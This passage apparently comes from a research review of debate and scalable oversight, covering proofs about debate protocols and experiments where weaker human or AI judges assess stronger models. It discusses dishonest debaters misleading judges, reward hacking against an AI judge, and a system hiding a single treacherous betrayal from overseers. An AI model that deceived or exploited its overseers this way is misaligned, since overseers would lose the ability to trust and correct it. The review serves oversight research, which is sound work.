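Human judgement is often uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements that vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of its methods. She must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has a clear flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

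The number of judgements now depends on how sensitive the whole calculation is. If shifting every judgement by up to one percentage point changes the chance of the final result by less than *K* points, the required number grows with *K*² but not with the length of the calculation. With *K* = 1, the published procedure still requires roughly 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. Researchers seldom try to keep such numbers small in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer.

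This protection requires the honest side to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgement at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may reach conclusions for which no such argument of manageable length exists. The neurologist could use this method only if she could justify what she concludes from a glance at the patient in steps that a layperson would accept.

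The theorem also takes human judgement as its standard of correctness. If people misjudge one step in 10,000, an argument of a million steps will contain about 100 errors that an honest debater cannot correct, and any of them might change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format meant to keep debates short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim in turn. A human judges the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimate was from the truth, but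 only if she names the direction correctly.

Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factors and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that there is a factor but not where, so he gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. To gain much, Alice has to find a range where 10% is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably pick an empty range, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she tries again in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

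The theorem has a part for each side. An honest prover can expect to come out ahead against any estimator, provided that she can answer every sub-question and her argument is stable. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator who keeps her average winnings low while using a limited multiple of her computing power. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

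whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all of its *q* sub-claims to be true has ρ = *q*.

The estimator's work can be far from trivial. With *q* sub-claims at each step, *d* rounds, a question of length *n* and an allowed error of η in the payoff, the bound grows in proportion to

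*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η².

The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1/4,096, and η must be even smaller for the payoff to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones.

An honest prover whose correct argument is delicate may lose, because the method cannot distinguish her from a liar whose argument has a flaw that nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. A more serious limitation for overseers is that the protection against liars holds only on average over many questions. Training on such debates could produce a system that is honest about nearly everything, but a system planning a single betrayal might need to lie about only one question.

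The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the error and credits three new co-authors with finding and fixing it.

### How delicate an argument may be

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler method that doesn't rely on averages. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob may either pick a sub-claim to dispute or try to show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows that it is, Alice loses.

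Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If she says that only 50 do, one mistake could be enough to make her conclusion false. Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50, so he would do better to object that her argument is too delicate.

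Bob's chance of success shrinks as the debate goes deeper, but more slowly than the number of claims grows. If every claim rests on 99 others for three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, on each attempt, so 191 attempts give him at least a 95% chance of catching Alice.

In this method, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. But Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* queries to find a flaw. For a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be correct, repeatedly halving the chain gives ten levels with ρ = 2 at each, so finding a flaw takes on the order of 2^10 = 1,024 queries. Debate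 then saves nothing over checking every step, unless Bob can work out for himself where the mistake is.

Doing better would require assumptions about how human judgements relate to one another. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single system with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, its proofs apply if the result would still hold when a small share of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Some conclusions in empirical science may meet the first condition, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to meet the second.

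*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the judge has to read when checking calculations made of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, which takes at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for *s* gates, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 33 for a billion. This would be very useful to an overseer facing more output than he could ever read, but the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address flaws that neither debater can find.

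These results rely on quite different assumptions about the debaters, but they all require a person or another weak judge to make judgements that take only ordinary ability.

| Result | Gap it bridges | What the judge must grasp | Relative ability of the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Irving and colleagues | Amount of computation | The last disputed step | Equally strong, with unlimited computing power and perfect play |
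| Amplification, Christiano and colleagues | Amount of thinking, as if by a large team | How to divide a question and combine the answers | No debaters; several copies of a model must do better than one |
| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Amount of checking, if a full written argument exists | The one step that Bob challenges | The honest side needs modest computing power, even against an unlimited liar |
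| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Amount of computation, even if nobody can find the flaw | The last sub-claim | An honest estimator may need a large but limited multiple of the prover's computing power; an honest prover must know the answer to every sub-question |
| Sensitivity-based debate, Li and colleagues | The same, for every individual question | The last sub-claim | The honest side can win whatever the other does; Bob's work grows with the argument's sensitivity |
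| Debate with little reading, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Amount of reading | One gate and its inputs | Both have unlimited computing power |

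## What the experiments with weaker judges tested

All of those proofs assume that the judge gets the final step right. Experiments can use real people and AI models as judges, but researchers first have to make the judges weaker than the systems they are judging. The simplest way is to hide information from the judges.

### A story the judge cannot read

Many early studies took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, including old science-fiction stories. On the hard questions in the collection, every reader with unlimited time to study the text answered correctly, while most readers with only 45 seconds answered incorrectly.

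In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write convincing arguments for both a right and a wrong answer. Reading these arguments did not help people who had not read the full text choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

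A longer and more interactive format did better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers, and a judge who had not read it could comment, ask questions and decide when to stop. Other sessions used consultancy, in which the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

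Debaters could make things up when describing the story, so the software let them include short quotations and certified that these were word for word. A certified quotation can still mislead if the next sentence of the story contradicts it. In a debate, the opponent has read that sentence too and has reason to quote it, whereas a lone consultant can leave it out. The judges' errors fit this explanation. In 52% of their mistakes after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, while in 46% of their mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or a quotation that would have helped.

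The debaters had private information but were not cleverer than the judges, since the same people filled both roles. With enough rounds, the judges would have had the same information. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story, and after about 55 rounds the judge could have read all of it. Judges lost a few points for every extra round, so they had a reason to stop much sooner.

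When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with the language model GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported clear gains from AI debaters, again with a hidden story and verified quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancies and 88% after debates. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. AI judges who could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between them and AI judges who had neither the story nor help.

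Khan and colleagues say their experts differed from their judges only in access to information, and in some of their debates the judge and the debaters were the same model. They also say their results depend on evidence the judge can verify, because without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Researchers still use hidden texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that they make the outcome of a debate more sensitive to reasoning skill, because the judge can rely only on the arguments. Hiding the text may be a good way to find out which debater reasons better, but it does not make either debater a better thinker than the judge.

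### When the judge can see everything

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. This early result is encouraging, but the assistant's mistakes weren't deliberate, and a judge may find it harder to deal with a system that argues for a false answer on purpose.

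The most direct evidence that the kind of gap matters comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

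When the judges could not see the article, all but the weakest did better with a debate than without help. When nothing was hidden from them, most of this benefit disappeared. On the text questions, one of the weaker judges did better with debate (p = 0.037, modest evidence given several comparisons), another showed no clear difference (p = 0.1), and the weakest did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but that is an easy standard because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

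On the questions that came with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. So an overseer who lacks information may gain more from reading the records than from hearing experts debate them. Records would not help as much if the overseer already had the facts but could not follow the reasoning, and the study found little benefit from debate in that situation.

The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of question differed in subject and difficulty. A judge that cannot see the article also starts close to guessing, so it has more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates.

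Judge accuracy can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir et al., 2025) points out that current language models are already fairly truthful, so a judge who believed everything would score well while providing no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much more reward an AI gets when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. A judge who believes everything gives the same reward either way, so he scores zero on this measure even if the AI normally tells the truth 90% of the time. The paper adds that there is no obvious way to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" a method delivers to the judge.

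More recent experiments, in which nothing was hidden from the judge, help explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. It then defended the solution either alone (consultancy) or against a second copy of itself acting as a critic (debate). A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives the share of problems each model could solve by itself and, in the last column, the gain from debate over consultancy. The gain is measured on a 100-point scale that counts recognising right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

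| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

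The gap in problem-solving does not predict the gain. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but only the first benefited. The third pair has a larger gap and did not benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge checked much less once there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairs.

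These critics could agree or disagree with the solution, and nobody told them to defend something false. The experiment therefore tests whether an honest expert can help a weaker judge. An overseer who learned to rely on such a critic would still need protection against one that lied.

Human judges may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true claim and another for a false one, in turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancies fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.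 In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and found a smaller gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from consultancy.

An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The participants lacked knowledge more than ability, since many could have settled the question with a good encyclopedia. The result is encouraging because debate helped people whose first opinion was wrong, without relying on a hidden text or certified quotations. But it is weak evidence that debate would help people judge plans they could not evaluate even after looking things up.

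AI judges in the same study gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models had answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had little room to improve.

### Advice from stronger chess players

In chess, players differ in skill but can all see the whole board. Members of the forum LessWrong used it for some informal trials. *Deception chess*, a post by LordWilmgaddark looking for volunteers, describes a game in which an inexperienced player faces a medium-strength chess program and gets advice from three stronger players. Two of them are trying to make him lose, and he can question all three but doesn't know which one is honest. The idea came from an analogy with researchers who take advice from an AI that may be malicious.

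The organiser analysed the first game in *Deception Chess*. He played the honest adviser, and the opponent was the program Komodo 12. A follow-up, *AI debate*, asked readers of modest chess strength to study a written debate about a chess position and guess which of two imaginary AIs was lying.

The player has to choose well repeatedly, so even if he avoids harmful advice on 95% of moves, he has only about a 13% chance of avoiding it throughout a 40-move game. The liars could also imitate Bostrom's treacherous turn by giving good advice until the game reaches a position he cannot judge, although he knows from the start that two of his advisers are against him.

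An adviser's advantage in these games comes mostly from practice, so it is closer to a neurologist's advantage over a layperson than to a person's over a dog. The player could also see further ahead if he had longer to think. Individual games between volunteers can show how such deception might work, but not how often it would. Beginners also make plenty of mistakes without being deceived, so to measure the effect of the lies, the organisers would need similar players to play many games with only honest advisers.

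### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak supervisors can train a stronger model as well as judge it. In weak-to-strong training, which Goel and colleagues used, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) made this a standard experiment. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiment tests whether the strong model can become more capable than its supervisor.

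This is a question about generalisation, meaning what a learner concludes from imperfect examples. Someone learning French from a teacher who often gets the gender of nouns wrong might copy the mistakes. If she has already read a lot of French, she might instead work out what the teacher meant to teach. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the mathematics and concludes that the weak model must generalise well, and that training the strong model too much on the weak model's labels can make it fit the errors in them.

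The experiment doesn't test resistance to deception, because the strong model has no reason or opportunity to fool the weak model that teaches it. The weak model finishes labelling before the strong one learns from the labels, so it never has to assess an argument or look for a lie. Researchers then check the strong model's answers against correct answers they already have. A system that planned to betray its overseers later could learn everything it could from the labels and get a perfect score.

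A supervisor who grades the model's own answers has a harder task, because the model can learn which mistakes the supervisor misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as its judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. The judge's approval determined the reward, and only the researchers could see whether the answers were correct.

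Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. The model was learning to satisfy the judge without being right, as Wen and colleagues had reported with human evaluators. With a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues got this result only after restricting the critic, which in earlier attempts had learned to persuade the judge whether or not it was right.

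In this experiment, the model started out slightly less skilled than the judge training it, which could solve about 67% of the new problems, and overtook the judge during training. The researchers also instructed the model to give wrong answers, but it soon learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because right answers were an easier way to win. This result is reassuring about a system that tries to win each debate, but less so about one that is waiting for a better opportunity to deceive its overseers.

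### More time, more drafts, more judges

To separate the effects of speed and number from those of better thinking, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only its thinking time or the number of copies. No oversight experiment seems to have focused on this, but several studies did something similar as a side test.

Khan and colleagues let a consultant write up to 16 drafts of its argument, and a preference model picked the one that seemed most persuasive. The judge became less accurate as the number of drafts increased, because the extra drafts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The consultant was the same model throughout and knew the same story, so this is direct evidence that a system can become better at misleading an overseer without becoming any deeper. The advantage could be one of speed or of number, since one model can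 write 16 drafts in a row or 16 copies can write one each.

The effect may differ when the system has an opponent who can also write more drafts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, though the debaters differed more in the model they used than in the number of drafts they wrote. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debaters were more persuasive when they wrote four drafts instead of one, but the judge's accuracy did not noticeably change.

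Other tests changed how much the judge could think. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, which either made no difference or made them less accurate. In the later training experiment, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much less reliable, and the model learned to exploit it sooner. Adding a round in which the model replied to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, so debate can partly make up for an overseer's lack of thinking time. Because the researchers restricted the judge's private reasoning and written response together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

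Carro and colleagues varied the number of judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted for the right answer 53.8% of the time, and panels of seven 56.3%. The difference could easily be chance. This result is weaker evidence against large panels than it seems, because the researchers had told some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. In half the panels, the copies told to hold the false belief outnumbered the others by one. With that split, adding copies could not help much unless the debate changed how they voted.

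When seven judges drawn from several different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Groups of people did better than single judges usually did. Their votes were right 62.5% of the time after they read a debate, up from 43.1% before.

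None of these tests gave a deceptive system more time to think than its overseer, though researchers could easily do so. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) limited the same models to different amounts of reasoning before answering, from zero to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning helps less and less and can eventually make answers worse. Both papers measured how well models did ordinary tasks. An oversight experiment could use the same model as both system and judge, allow the system sixteen times as much reasoning as the judge, and then swap the limits.

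### Which gaps have had a test

The table leaves out ordinary weak-to-strong training, since nobody in it is trying to persuade a judge.

| Gap | What researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the judge could read the text | Debate usually helped in the later studies, but reading the text helped more |
| Knowledge | Unfamiliar topics, with no sources to quote | Debate helped people somewhat, with mixed results for AI judges |
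| Skill | Stronger models arguing before weaker judges who saw everything | Little benefit in 2024; in 2026, a benefit when the critic judged solutions better than the judge did |
| The overseer's thinking time | The same AI judge with and without room to reason | Cutting its reasoning made it easier to exploit, and an extra round of debate partly compensated |
| The system's number of attempts | One draft or the best of several from the same model | More drafts helped a lone adviser mislead the judge |
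| Number of overseers | Panels of three or seven AI judges | No clear gain from size, some gain from using different models |

These experiments did not test several of the gaps between AI and overseer that worry people most. None gave a system anything like the millionfold speed advantage that Vinge imagined, or had hundreds of copies coordinate a false story for an overseer who could question them. Most of the deceivers were also acting on instructions. A debater told to defend a false answer has a private intention, but the judge knows that one of the two debaters must be wrong, while a real overseer may not know whether anyone is lying.

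Almost all the experiments also tested one question at a time. In Khan and colleagues' debates before human judges, the side arguing for the wrong answer won 12% of the time. That rate would be far too low for a system that had to lie successfully many times, but a system that needed to succeed only once, and could choose the question, might succeed much more often.

It is harder to test judges against a system that surpasses the best human minds in quality, because researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answer. In these experiments, the answer came from people who had read the text, a reference solution, or a computer test. Mathematics may now offer a way around this. A system could argue for a theorem that no person had been able to prove, a copy could argue against it, and human judges could judge the debate without seeing the machine-checked proof. The proof would then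 show whether the judges were right.
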